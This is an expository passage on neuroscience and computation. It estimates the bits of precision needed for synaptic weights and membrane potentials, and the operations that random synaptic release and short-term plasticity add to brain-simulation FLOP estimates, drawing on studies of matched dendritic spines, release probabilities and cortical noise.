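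Koch's figure is an upper limit, and the precision that matters for firing may be much lower. A range of 100 millivolts includes the full height of a spike, but a program can record a spike with one bit. A neuron that rests at −65 millivolts and fires at −50 has only 15 millivolts in which to add up its inputs. With 1 millivolt of noise, that range contains about 15 distinguishable levels, or 3.9 bits.

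### Pairs of synapses with the same history

Noise is harder to measure in a synapse's weight than in a voltage, because an experimenter can't easily tell whether a difference in strength between two synapses reflects experience or noise. Measuring the noise requires two synapses that should be identical.

An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite, so both receive the same spikes on the same receiving branch. If this shared history determines a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecise the process is. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) looked for such pairs in electron-microscope reconstructions of tissue from three adult rats. The tissue came from area CA1 of the hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories.

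Bartol and colleagues measured dendritic spines, the small bumps on a dendrite where most excitatory synapses sit. The volume of a spine's head correlates with the synapse's contact area, number of vesicles ready for release and strength. The main block of tissue, 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, contained 287 complete spines. It held ten matched pairs, and the other two rats supplied seven more. They excluded three further pairs from one axon swelling that synapsed with three spines, because those spines might have competed for the same vesicles.

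The matched spines were nearly the same size. The median coefficient of variation (CV) within a pair, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.083, so the larger head in a typical pair had about 18% more volume than the smaller. Small spines matched as closely as large ones. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the spines had a CV of 0.39 and were no more alike than spines picked at random. The chance of 17 random pairs matching as well as the real ones was about 1 in 5,000.

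The next step was to count how many sizes with this much scatter fit between the smallest spine head and the largest, which was 60 times bigger. Bartol and colleagues gave each size a band reaching *z* standard deviations to either side of its mean and laid the bands end to end:

number of sizes = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × CV × *z*)

They chose *z* so that 69% of the spines belonging to a given size would fall inside that size's band, a threshold common in perception experiments. This makes *z* about 1.015 and each size 17% larger than the one below. Covering a factor of 60 takes about 26 steps of 17%, and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

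Bartol and colleagues call 26 a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make matched pairs look less alike than they are. These errors were small, with a median of about 1% of a spine's volume. Choices in the analysis matter more, and most of them lower the count.

### The same tissue counted again

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, the group (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) later reanalyzed the ten pairs from the main block and reported a median CV of 0.12, up from 0.083, for the same spines. They used the standard deviation formula preferred for small samples, which divides by one less than the number of measurements. With two measurements, this multiplies the result by 1.41, and 1.41 × 0.083 is about 0.12.

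The table below puts both values into the 2015 formula and varies the share of spines that must fall within their own band.

| Share within own band | Sizes (bits) at CV 0.083 | Sizes (bits) at CV 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 26 (4.7) | 19 (4.2) |
| 76% | 23 (4.5) | 16 (4.0) |
| 95% | 15 (3.9) | 11 (3.4) |
| 99% | 12 (3.5) | 9 (3.1) |

The number of sizes falls by a factor of three from one corner of the table to the other, while the number of bits stays between 3 and 5.

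Samavat and colleagues also replaced the formula with a program that sorts all 288 spine heads by volume and starts a bin with the smallest. It adds larger heads to the bin as long as the CV between each one and the smallest stays within 0.12. The first head that differs by more than that starts a new bin. This produced 24 bins, with a standard error of 5.4. Some sizes are more common than others, with 36 of the 288 heads in one bin, so the estimate is 4.1 bits per synapse rather than the log₂ 24 = 4.59 bits that 24 equally common sizes would give. About 17 equally common sizes would also store 4.1 bits.

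The new method is much less sensitive to an unusual spine. Adding one very large spine from an earlier study raises the 2015 method's count from 26 to 39, because that method fills the whole gap below the new spine with sizes that no spine has. The new method's count rises only from 24 to 25 bins. Even the increase from 26 to 39 adds only 0.6 bits.

Making the bins one median CV wide is a lenient choice, although Samavat and colleagues say that their method has no free parameters. Half of the matched pairs differ by more than the median, so two synapses with the same history will often land in different bins. Ideally, a count of "distinguishable" sizes would put them in the same bin.

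In a Salk Institute statement (2024), Samavat said the results showed that the brain is "highly precise when it makes synapses weaker or stronger". The evidence for this is ten pairs from one rat, and it covers only one type of synapse. Estimates for the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, are much lower, roughly 2 to 3 bits, and matched pairs there don't show the close correlation found in CA1.

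A calculation that doesn't rely on matched pairs also gives a lower number of bits. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, collected published averages and standard deviations of spine sizes from several mammals and brain regions. They fitted standard probability curves to the sizes and assumed that the noise was the small fluctuations caused by molecules inside a spine. They estimated that spine volume and surface area hold 2 to 3 bits on average, and 2.7 to 2.8 bits in the rat hippocampus.

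Karbowski and Urban found more information, 4 to 5 bits, in the length of a spine. But in the CA1 pairs, spine neck length did not match well, and Bartol and colleagues concluded that its regulation is not important for synaptic strength. This is a good reason for caution about bit counts based on anatomy, because a feature can take many distinguishable values without affecting the signal.

### Large, small, and the variation in between

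All these counts depend on the assumption that synapses vary smoothly in size. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) found evidence for two classes instead, with graded variation within each. They mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of a single type in a mouse's visual cortex. Two overlapping bell curves fitted the logarithms of the spine volumes far better than one. About 77% of synapses belonged to a class with a typical spine volume of 0.04 cubic micrometres, and the rest to a class with a typical volume about four and a half times larger.

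In 160 cases, one neuron made exactly two synapses on another. These pairs resemble the ones in CA1, except that the two synapses were often on different branches, at a median distance of 46.5 micrometres. Both synapses were small in 49% of pairs, both were large in 33%, and one was small and the other large in the remaining 18%, so the two tended to be in the same size class. Once Dorkenwald and colleagues allowed for class, the remaining variation in size was not significantly correlated between the two synapses.

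By this measure, the two synapses' shared history determines at most about one bit. Based on the percentages above, knowing one synapse's class gives only about 0.3 bits of information about the other's.

The evidence that synapse sizes fall into two separate states is weaker than the evidence that a single bell curve doesn't fit them. A test for two peaks in the sizes of the 320 paired synapses was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the peaks disappeared when the researchers included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the tissue. They attribute this to those axons coming from many types of neuron, each with its own range of synapse sizes, which overlap and hide the peaks.

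It isn't obvious how this fits with the estimate of 4.7 bits in CA1. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that most of the graded variation is spontaneous fluctuation, which other researchers have seen continue when drugs block neural activity. Independent fluctuations of that size would spoil the close match within the CA1 pairs, so if they are right, the two regions must differ. They also mention that signals local to a stretch of dendrite might set the graded part instead. The two synapses in each CA1 pair sat within a few micrometres of each other and would share such signals, while synapses on separate branches would not. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody has yet shown it to be right.

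A program that has to reproduce a neuron's voltage needs the graded differences in synapse size, whatever their cause, because a larger synapse passes more current. If those differences are random drift, a program that only has to perform the brain's tasks could drop them and might then manage with one or two bits per weight.

### From size to strength

Every estimate from electron microscopy uses size as a proxy for synaptic strength. Strength need not be proportional to volume for the number of steps to hold. If strength rose only as the square root of volume, the 60-fold range would shrink to less than 8-fold, but each 17% step would also shrink to 8%, so there would still be 26 steps.

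Scatter is a more serious problem, because if two spines of equal size can differ in strength, some of the levels that a microscope can distinguish make no difference to the receiving neuron. Bartol and colleagues mention recordings from the neocortex in which one axon contacted the same cell several times. The release probabilities at those contacts were highly correlated, but their variability was about ten times what Bartol and colleagues found for spine size. With a CV of 0.83 and the same 60-fold range, their formula gives four levels, or 2 bits. Some of the extra variability may come from estimating each probability from a limited number of trials, so 2 bits could be too low.

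### A precise weight and a crude signal

Even if a synapse stores its weight with 4.7 bits of precision, a single spike arrival conveys very little of that information. The synapse in the earlier example releases transmitter on one arrival in four, so its effect varies between arrivals with a CV of 1.73, and the noise is larger than the average signal. The signal-to-noise power ratio is one third, and Shannon's formula gives ½ × log₂(1.33), or 0.2 bits. This is only a rough guide, because all-or-nothing release is far from the bell-curve noise that the formula assumes.

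Averaging over spikes reduces noise slowly. Bartol and colleagues calculated that, if failed releases were the only source of noise, a synapse with release probability *p* would have to average over (1 − *p*) / (*p* × CV²) spikes to bring the CV down to 0.083.

| Release probability | Spikes | Time at 1 spike per second | Time at 25 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52 seconds |
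| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 6 seconds |

At the standard calculation's rate of one spike every two seconds, the synapse with a release probability of 0.25 would need about 15 minutes. Other sources of noise would make these times longer.

The table describes how a synapse could set its size so precisely. Bartol and colleagues point to CaMKII, an enzyme in the spine that adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours and helps trigger the changes in size. The same arithmetic applies to a neuron reading a weight from the effects of its spikes. The neuron would need minutes to distinguish neighbouring levels at one synapse, and most of what a brain does takes much less time.

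Noise hides a rounding error in a program's stored weight only for a limited time, because noise averages out over many arrivals and the rounding error doesn't. If the program stores a weight 20% too high, every arrival is 20% too strong on average. For the synapse above, the noise in the average falls to 20% after 75 arrivals, or two and a half minutes at one spike every two seconds, and after that the rounding error is larger. A 2% error would take 7,500 arrivals, or about four hours, to match the noise.

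An operation count should therefore base the number of bits for each weight on the precision of storage. In the simple model, the program reads an average weight from memory and adds it to the membrane potential, so that average has to be accurate. A program that simulates each release at random still has to store the release probability and the size of the effect, and errors in those persist as well. The precision of a single transmission measures how much information about the weight each arrival carries. It shows that the receiving neuron tolerates a lot of random error from any one synapse, so storage precision is a cautious choice, and fewer bits might be enough for tasks that take seconds.

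### Are 8 bits enough?

Carlsmith compares the 4.7 bits from CA1 with several lower estimates. A 2008 review by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom cites evidence for 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits per synapse. Anthony Zador allows "a few" bits for graded strengths. Lahiri and Ganguli put the number of distinguishable strengths as low as two, or one bit, but also cite CA1 recordings in which synapses changed strength in graded steps.

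These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The estimate of about 1 bit rests partly on theories of memory, which divide the amount of information a network can store and retrieve by its number of synapses. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* treats the logarithm of the number of states as an upper limit that only an ideal observer with direct access to the synapse could reach, whereas a network has to recover information through its spikes. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, which modelled synapses with up to about eight states, found that extra states hardly increase the information stored per synapse when there are few synapses. With many synapses, capacity per synapse grows with the number of states but shrinks as the number of synapses rises. A network might thus retrieve less than one bit per synapse and still need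 several bits for each weight, so a capacity of 0.25 bits per synapse doesn't mean that quarter-bit arithmetic would be enough.

Carlsmith bases his guess of 8 bits on these estimates and on Koch's 6 to 7 bits for the membrane potential. He gives no derivation, but a calculation for each quantity supports the guess.

The number of bits needed for the membrane potential depends on how much noise rounding adds. With 8 bits covering a range of 100 millivolts, the typical rounding error is 0.11 millivolts. Added to the natural noise of 1 millivolt, this error raises the total noise by 0.6%. Seven bits would raise it by 2.5% and six by 10%.

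For weights, the format matters as much as the number of bits. The 26 synapse sizes in CA1 are each 17% larger than the last, so 5 bits are enough only if the stored values have the same spacing. If the values are evenly spaced, the step has to be fine enough for the smallest synapse, and covering a 60-fold range takes about 350 steps, or 8.5 bits. An 8-bit integer is slightly too coarse, but only for the weakest synapses. A small floating-point number works better, because three exponent bits cover the six doublings in a 60-fold range and three more bits divide each doubling into eight steps, all finer than 17%. One more bit, to mark the synapse as excitatory or inhibitory, brings the total to seven.

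Some computer engineers argue from noise alone that 8 bits are enough for a synapse. They say there is so much electrical and chemical interference that a precision of 1 part in 256 is already generous, and that finer precision would not affect whether the next neuron fires. The principle is sound, but 256 comes from standard computer formats, not from a measurement. The measured noise would justify about 100 levels for a voltage, 10 to 30 for a CA1 weight, and barely two for a single transmission. The same engineers pair their 8-bit weights with a 16-bit running total for the membrane potential, which leaves room for the extra bits that short time steps require.

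## Counting synaptic transmissions that fail

At many synapses, most arriving spikes release no transmitter, so a count based on arrivals includes many events in which nothing reaches the next neuron. The total can be divided by four or five to exclude these failures only if the program can skip them without first working out which arrivals will fail.

### Release as a random draw

A release site is a spot on the axon's ending where a vesicle can merge with the membrane. In the standard model, a synapse has *n* such sites, and at each spike arrival every site independently releases a vesicle with probability *p*. The number released then follows the binomial distribution, which also gives the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin:

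chance of releasing exactly *k* vesicles = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The mean number of vesicles released is np, the variance is np(1 − p), and the probability that none are released is (1 − p)ⁿ. The release probability of the whole synapse is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is higher than p if there is more than one site.

With one site and p = 0.25, three in four arrivals fail. With five such sites, 24% of arrivals fail, 40% release one vesicle, 26% release two, and 10% release three or more. The mean rises from 0.25 to 1.25 vesicles, while the coefficient of variation falls from 1.73 to 0.77, so extra sites make a synapse stronger and steadier. Real synapses vary more than this because the effect of a vesicle can differ from one to the next.

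### Measured release probabilities

An experimenter who stimulates an axon and sees no response can't assume that the synapse failed to release transmitter. The stimulus might not have triggered a spike, or the spike might have died out before reaching the synapse. In 1994, Allen and Stevens examined four possible causes of unreliable transmission and ruled out three as significant causes. The main cause was random release at synapses with a low capacity to release transmitter.

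How often release fails depends heavily on the preparation. Borst (2010), in *The low synaptic release probability in vivo*, reported that measurements in brain slices and cultured neurons give average release probabilities as high as 0.5, but argued from indirect evidence that the value in living animals is much lower. A synapse that releases half its ready vesicles at one spike has fewer left for the next, so its effect should depend on how recently it was active. In living animals, the effect is relatively independent of recent activity. One possible explanation Borst gives for the lower probability is that the fluid around neurons contains less calcium in living animals. Calcium does affect release. Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022), in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, found that hippocampal synapses typically release single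 vesicles when release probability is low and switch to several at high calcium.

Erik De Schutter said that about 20% of spikes trigger release in the central nervous system, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019). A round value of 0.25 is close to that, but the fraction varies widely between synapses.

Some of these differences come from the number of sites. Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex and then found the synapses between them with an electron microscope. They estimated an average of at least 2.7 release sites per synapse. Schuhknecht, in a doctoral thesis on the same kind of connection, studied ten connections with 16 synapses in total and reported an average of 6.9 sites per connection and a release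 probability of 0.6 per site. With those averages, a connection would fail completely about once in 550 arriving spikes. With values at the low ends of both uncertainty ranges, about 4 sites and a probability of 0.4, it would fail about once in eight. The ten connections were also stronger than the others recorded in the project, so they may be unusually reliable.

The same type of connection can be reliable in one part of the cortex and unreliable in another. Schwarze, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors as a synaptic correlate*, compared pairs of large neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning and other complex functions, with pairs in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. All values below are medians from mouse brain slices.

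| | Prefrontal | Somatosensory |
|---|---|---|
| Release sites per connection | 2.1 | 8 |
| Probability per site | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Failures predicted by (1 − p)ⁿ | about 25% | under 0.1% |
| Failures observed | 16% | 0% |

The probabilities per site are not significantly different, and most of the gap in reliability comes from the number of sites. But *p* can also differ greatly. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* reports that *p* is about 0.4 where certain hippocampal neurons contact one type of inhibitory cell and about a tenth of that where they contact another. With five sites, 8% of arrivals would fail at the first type and 82% at the second.

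Results from rodents may also be a poor guide to the human brain. For one type of connection, Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016) found 6.2 sites at each point of release in human tissue and 1.6 in rats (*Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*). If *p* were 0.25 in both species, 17% of arrivals would fail in the human tissue and 63% in the rat's. But connections with many sites can still be unreliable. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data in which 30% to 40% of transmissions fail completely even with as many as ten sites, which implies a *p* of about 0.1.

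### Three ways to count

Suppose 10¹⁴ spikes a second arrive at synapses that each have one release site and a release probability of p = 0.25. On average, 2.5 × 10¹³ arrivals a second trigger a release and 7.5 × 10¹³ fail. An estimate can count every arrival, only the successes, or every arrival plus the random draw that determines whether it succeeds.

| What the count includes | Operations per arrival | Operations per second |
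|---|---|---|
| Every arrival, adding the average effect | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
| Successful releases only | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Every arrival, with a new 32-bit random number | 7.25 | 7.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Every arrival, with 8 bits of a shared random number | 3.75 | 3.75 × 10¹⁴ |

The figure of 2.5 × 10¹³ leaves out the operations needed to determine which transmissions succeed. A program that keeps the randomness has to generate and test a random number at every arrival. The simple xorshift generator makes each 32-bit number from the previous one with six integer operations, three shifts and three exclusive-ors. The comparison brings the total to seven, and an addition on a quarter of the arrivals brings the average to 7.25. Failures save some additions, but generating and testing the random numbers takes far more operations.

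Splitting each 32-bit number into four 8-bit pieces reduces the generator's share to 1.5 operations per arrival, plus one to extract the piece. Eight bits set the probability in steps of 1/256, which is much finer than the measurements can resolve. *Release probability increases towards distal dendrites boosting high-frequency signal transfer*, for example, reports successes counted over 14 to 30 trials at each synapse. If the true probability is 0.25, the standard error is about 0.1.

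A program can avoid testing every synapse by drawing at random how many to skip before the next successful transmission. When a neuron with 3,000 synapses fires and each synapse transmits with probability *p* = 0.25, the program visits only about 750 of them. But each skip needs its own random number, plus a logarithm or a table lookup. Skipping takes less arithmetic than adding the average effect 3,000 times only if each success, including the skip, takes fewer than 1/*p* operations. At *p* = 0.25 the limit is four operations, fewer than the six that xorshift needs to generate one random number. At *p* = 0.05 the limit is 20, and skipping may become worthwhile. The synapses in the list must also have the same *p*, or the program needs further draws to correct for the differences.

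Skipping failed transmissions would also do little to reduce memory traffic, which limits large brain simulations more than arithmetic does. Processors typically fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes, enough for 64 weights at 8 bits each. If each synapse fails 75% of the time, the chance that all 64 fail is 0.75⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million. The computer would therefore still load almost every block.

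For a synapse with several sites, the program can draw one random number instead of one per site and compare it with a short table of binomial probabilities. With five sites at p = 0.25, this takes two or three comparisons on average.

This arithmetic largely supports the view of Carlsmith and Paul Christiano that sampling takes little computation. Carlsmith adds that noise is generally easier to put into an information-processing system than to keep out, though he accepts that this doesn't translate directly into a number of FLOPs. The handful of operations that sampling needs is small next to his high-end allowance of 100 FLOPs per arrival, but it multiplies the total by four to seven under his low-end allowance of one. A strict FLOP count would leave out most of this increase, because shifts and exclusive-ors are not floating-point operations.

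Generating the random numbers may not require the most computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), Eliasmith reported that nearly all of his models work with random transmission but need more synapses with it. He leaves the randomness out mainly because the large computers available to him are deterministic, and he would probably use it if cheap stochastic computers existed.

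### When the average will do

At p = 0.25, adding the average effect at every arrival takes less work than any other practical method. It is accurate when a neuron's total input is far from the firing threshold, or when only the sum over many arrivals matters.

The earlier neuron shows where this goes wrong. It rests at −65 millivolts and fires at −50, and each release raises its voltage by 2 millivolts, or 0.5 per arrival on average. If spikes arrive at different synapses almost simultaneously, the neuron needs eight releases to fire.

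| Spikes arriving together | Average rise (mV) | Program using averages | Program using random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | never fires | fires 0.04% of the time |
| 28 | 14 | never fires | fires 40% of the time |
| 32 | 16 | always fires | fires 57% of the time |
| 60 | 30 | always fires | fires 99% of the time |

The two programs agree well at 10 and 60 arrivals but poorly in between. Averaging over a long run doesn't remove the disagreement near threshold. A neuron that repeatedly receives 28 spikes at once never fires in one program and fires two times out of five in the other, so even its average firing rate is wrong.

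The random program behaves more like the averaged one when each release has a smaller effect. Schuhknecht found that a single vesicle raised the voltage by about 0.28 millivolts, much less than the 2 millivolts in the example. If each release adds 0.2 millivolts and ten times as many spikes arrive, the random program fires about 27% of the time when the average rise is 14 millivolts and 76% of the time when it is 16. The averaged program never fires at 14 millivolts and always fires at 16, so the two still differ considerably.

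The calyx of Held, a very large synapse in the auditory system, has a wide safety margin. Lorteije, Rusu and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability and precision of the mouse calyx of Held synapse*, found that its release probability is low in living mice, yet the receiving neuron seldom fails to fire, because each vesicle has a large effect and successive responses add up. The failures that did occur were typically due to random variation in the size of the response or to a temporary weakening of the neuron's own spikes. The low release probability also made the timing of those spikes less precise. A program using averages would reproduce nearly all of this neuron's spikes but miss the variation in their timing.

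A compromise is to add up the average effects of the arrivals and then add random noise to the neuron's voltage. Each arrival contributes np(1 − p) times the squared effect of one vesicle to the variance of that noise. The program then draws one random number per neuron at each time step instead of drawing at each synapse. With 1-millisecond steps, 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁴ draws a second, as many as there are arrivals in the example. This method needs fewer random numbers only if the steps are longer, the neurons fire more often, or the program adds noise only when a neuron is close to threshold.

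### How much information gets through

An unreliable synapse passes on less information about the spikes it receives, and we can calculate the loss using Shannon's theory. Suppose spikes arrive at random, once every two seconds on average, and time is divided into 1-millisecond intervals. Specifying which intervals contain a spike takes 6.2 bits per second. If the synapse releases on a quarter of arrivals and never releases without a spike, its releases convey 1.4 bits per second, or 22% of the original. Five such synapses in parallel convey 4.5 bits per second, or 72%. *Detecting and Estimating Signals over Noisy and Unreliable Synapses* (2000) similarly concludes, using values from the neocortex, that a single synapse there can't transmit reliably but a small number in parallel do much better.

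Only the part of this that survives in the receiving neuron's spikes matters for the rest of the brain. Zador (1998), in *Impact of synaptic unreliability on the information transmitted by spiking neurons*, studied an integrate-and-fire neuron driven by many independent, unreliable synapses. This model is simple enough that the information in its output can be computed exactly. Because the neuron's spike mechanism can be precise to a few milliseconds or less, Zador suggested that synapses are the main bottleneck. The information rate changed smoothly as synapses became more reliable, with no sudden switch from an unreliable mode to a reliable one.

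Whether more reliable synapses raised or lowered the information in a neuron's output depended on how the spikes carry information. If their fine timing matters, several synapses from the same axon can make up for unreliable release. If only the number of spikes in a fairly long window matters, making the synapses more reliable reduces the information in the output. Replacing random release with its average removes this unreliability, so it could raise or lower the information that a simulated neuron passes on.

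These results suggest that a program's accuracy should be judged by a neuron's output as well as by its average input. They don't determine an operation count, because a synapse that conveys 22% of the information doesn't take 22% of the arithmetic to simulate. Simulating its failures also takes operations.

### Release that depends on recent spikes

So far *p* has been constant, but at real synapses it changes from one spike to the next. Calcium left over from a spike can make the next release more likely, which is called facilitation. A release also uses up vesicles, which can make the next response smaller, an effect called depression. Both effects fade within a fraction of a second to several seconds, and together they are called short-term plasticity.

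Schwarze and colleagues saw both when they triggered two spikes 20 milliseconds apart. In the prefrontal cortex the second response was typically 18% larger than the first, and in the somatosensory cortex it was 22% smaller. Simple depletion can't explain the somatosensory result. With a release probability of 0.66 per site, the first spike would empty two thirds of the sites, and the second response would be a third as large. Vesicles must therefore refill the sites quickly, or the remaining vesicles must become easier to release.

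A common type of model stores two numbers for each synapse, the fraction of sites that are empty (*y*) and the current probability per site (*u*). At each spike arrival, the program makes three calculations:

average number released = n × u × (1 − y)

new y = y + u × (1 − y)

new u = u + a × (1 − u)

The constant *a* sets the strength of facilitation. Between spikes, *y* decays towards zero and *u* towards its resting value, so the program needs two decay factors at the next arrival. The time since the last spike is about the same for all the synapses on an axon, so if they share time constants, the program computes these factors once per spike and reuses them thousands of times. The remaining operations take about 11 FLOPs per arrival, including scaling the weight and adding it to the voltage.

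At 10¹⁴ arrivals a second, 11 FLOPs per arrival comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, compared with 10¹⁴ at one FLOP per arrival. This is a rough estimate of the extra work that Barak Pearlmutter was unsure about, and it is near the bottom of Adam Marblestone's range of 10 to 100 FLOPs per arrival. Storing *y* and *u* for 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses at 8 bits per number would add 600 terabytes to the 300 needed for the weights.

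In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019), Zador multiplied 10¹⁰ cortical neurons by 1,000 connections and one spike a second to get 10¹³ FLOP/s, which allows one FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse. He also called short-term plasticity his favourite candidate for how the brain holds information for longer than a membrane or synaptic current does. Including it at 11 FLOPs per arriving spike would raise his estimate to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

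Combining short-term plasticity with random release makes averaging harder to justify. A site becomes empty only if it released a vesicle, so the result of each draw affects the odds of the next. Maass and Zador proposed a simple model that includes both features and is easy to use in networks of integrate-and-fire neurons. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* found, in simulations with realistic firing patterns, that short-term plasticity lets synapses with very different resting probabilities transmit information at similar rates. A program that tracks recent activity might therefore need only a rough resting value of *p* for each synapse.

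There are good reasons not to add 11 FLOPs to every arrival automatically. Borst's evidence that responses in living animals depend little on recent history suggests that short-term plasticity is weaker there than in slices. Low firing rates are another reason, because they leave fewer spikes close together. If a neuron fires at random once every two seconds on average, only about 10% of its spikes follow the previous one within 200 milliseconds. Real neurons often fire in bursts, which would raise that share.

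De Schutter questions whether a simple draw is enough because, as he told Open Philanthropy, nobody has fully explained why so many spikes fail to trigger release. *Intrinsic variability in Pv, RRP size, Ca2+ channel repertoire, and presynaptic potentiation* lists several known influences on release besides recent spikes: the type of receiving neuron, the synapse's position on the dendrite, and the local concentration of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. The first two change slowly or not at all, so a program can include them in a stored value of *p* without more computation per arrival. If the GABA concentration varied from moment to moment, the program would need to update it, although nearby synapses could share one value. The computation would increase sharply only if each synapse had to combine many fast-changing influences separately. A calculation of 100 FLOPs at every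 arrival would bring the example to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but no measurement yet shows that synapses do anything this complex.

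## Whether neural noise does useful work

A program can leave out the randomness of synaptic release or simulate it with several operations per spike arrival. The right choice depends on whether the brain uses the randomness. The brain may only tolerate it because reliability takes energy, or may use it to weigh possibilities, detect faint signals or learn. Some of the variation in neural recordings is not random, and a program that replaced it with random numbers would lose part of the signal.

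### Intrinsic and apparent noise

Intrinsic noise comes from chance molecular events, such as an ion channel opening or a vesicle failing to release. It would remain even if an experimenter could repeat a stimulus with every cell in the same state. Apparent noise has a definite cause the experimenter can't see, such as a small movement by the animal or a signal from another part of the brain. Both make a neuron's response to the same stimulus vary.

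In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) recorded from single neurons in slices of rat cortex and blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs, which removed most hidden causes of variation. They repeatedly injected the same current into each neuron. With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds across trials. By the last spike, this had grown to 31 milliseconds because small differences in the intervals between spikes added up.

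When the current fluctuated instead, as the combined input from many synapses does, all the neurons could repeat the timing of nearly all their spikes to within a millisecond throughout each trial. The upward swings in current that triggered spikes were only about as large as ten small synaptic currents arriving within 10 milliseconds.

The step from voltage to spike therefore adds little noise. Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately left out synaptic transmission, where release failures occur, so their result doesn't show that a whole circuit is this reliable.

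Natural stimuli also fluctuate. *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997) reports that a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly fires irregularly when the motion is constant but much more reproducibly when it varies in a natural way. For *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues tracked the whisker movements of awake mice, which would otherwise have been a hidden cause of variation in firing. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron can't fire a fraction of a spike, so if it averages 1.5 spikes per touch, the smallest possible variance is 0.25, from firing once on half the touches and twice on the rest. Purely random firing with the same average would have a variance of 1.5.

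Neurons that follow fixed rules can still fire irregularly. In the model from *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons fire deterministically, but their spike trains look random by the usual statistical tests, even after the noisy input to the network has stopped.

Variation that looks like noise only because its inputs are hidden adds nothing to an operation count. A program that simulates those inputs reproduces the variation with operations already in the total.

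### What one extra spike changes

Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, with long-range wiring based on scans of a human brain. They ran the model twice without noise from the same starting state, but added a single spike to one neuron in the second run. After 400 milliseconds, on average, the total activity in the two runs differed by one standard deviation, and eventually every neuron behaved differently. Removing a spike had the same effect.

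Physicists call a system chaotic if it amplifies tiny differences in this way. Chaos can make activity look random without any source of noise, as *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* points out. Izhikevich and Edelman weren't sure whether their result meant that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps determine what the brain does next.

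*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) supports the first interpretation with evidence from living rats. One extra spike in a cortical neuron produced about 28 more among the neurons it connects to. The paper calculates that this amplification makes the membrane potential fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of any stimulus. Reliable computation would then require either a code based on firing rates or very large, fast rises in voltage, which the recordings rarely showed.

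Fluctuations of this size would reduce the effective precision of the membrane potential. The earlier neuron had 15 millivolts between rest and threshold, which gave 3.9 bits with 1 millivolt of noise. With 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts of noise, it would have three to seven distinguishable levels, or 1.7 to 2.8 bits.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) separated the effects of noise and chaos in a detailed simulation of 31,346 rat cortical neurons. They saved the state of the model and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltage difference between the two runs had grown to more than half its eventual size. With the noise switched off and one spike added, the runs separated more slowly but ended up about as far apart. In a third test, each neuron received a fixed recording of its input spikes, so the network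 could not amplify differences. The noise alone produced smaller differences.

Random synaptic transmission was the most important noise source in the model. But weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, briefly overcame noise and chaos and produced spikes whose timing was reliable to within milliseconds. The rat recordings therefore don't rule out precise timing just after a stimulus arrives.

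In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the effects of extra spikes are not pure noise. They used light to make single neurons in awake mice fire a few extra spikes, typically one to seven, within 132 milliseconds. About 15% of the recorded neighbours fired more in response, compared with the 2.5% that their statistical test would flag by chance. About 60% of the time, a program could identify the stimulated neuron, out of up to ten candidates, from the activity of the other neurons.

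This information faded quickly once the stimulation ended. The program also had on the order of a hundred trials per neuron to train on and access to the whole recorded population, so it isn't clear that another part of the brain could extract the same information.

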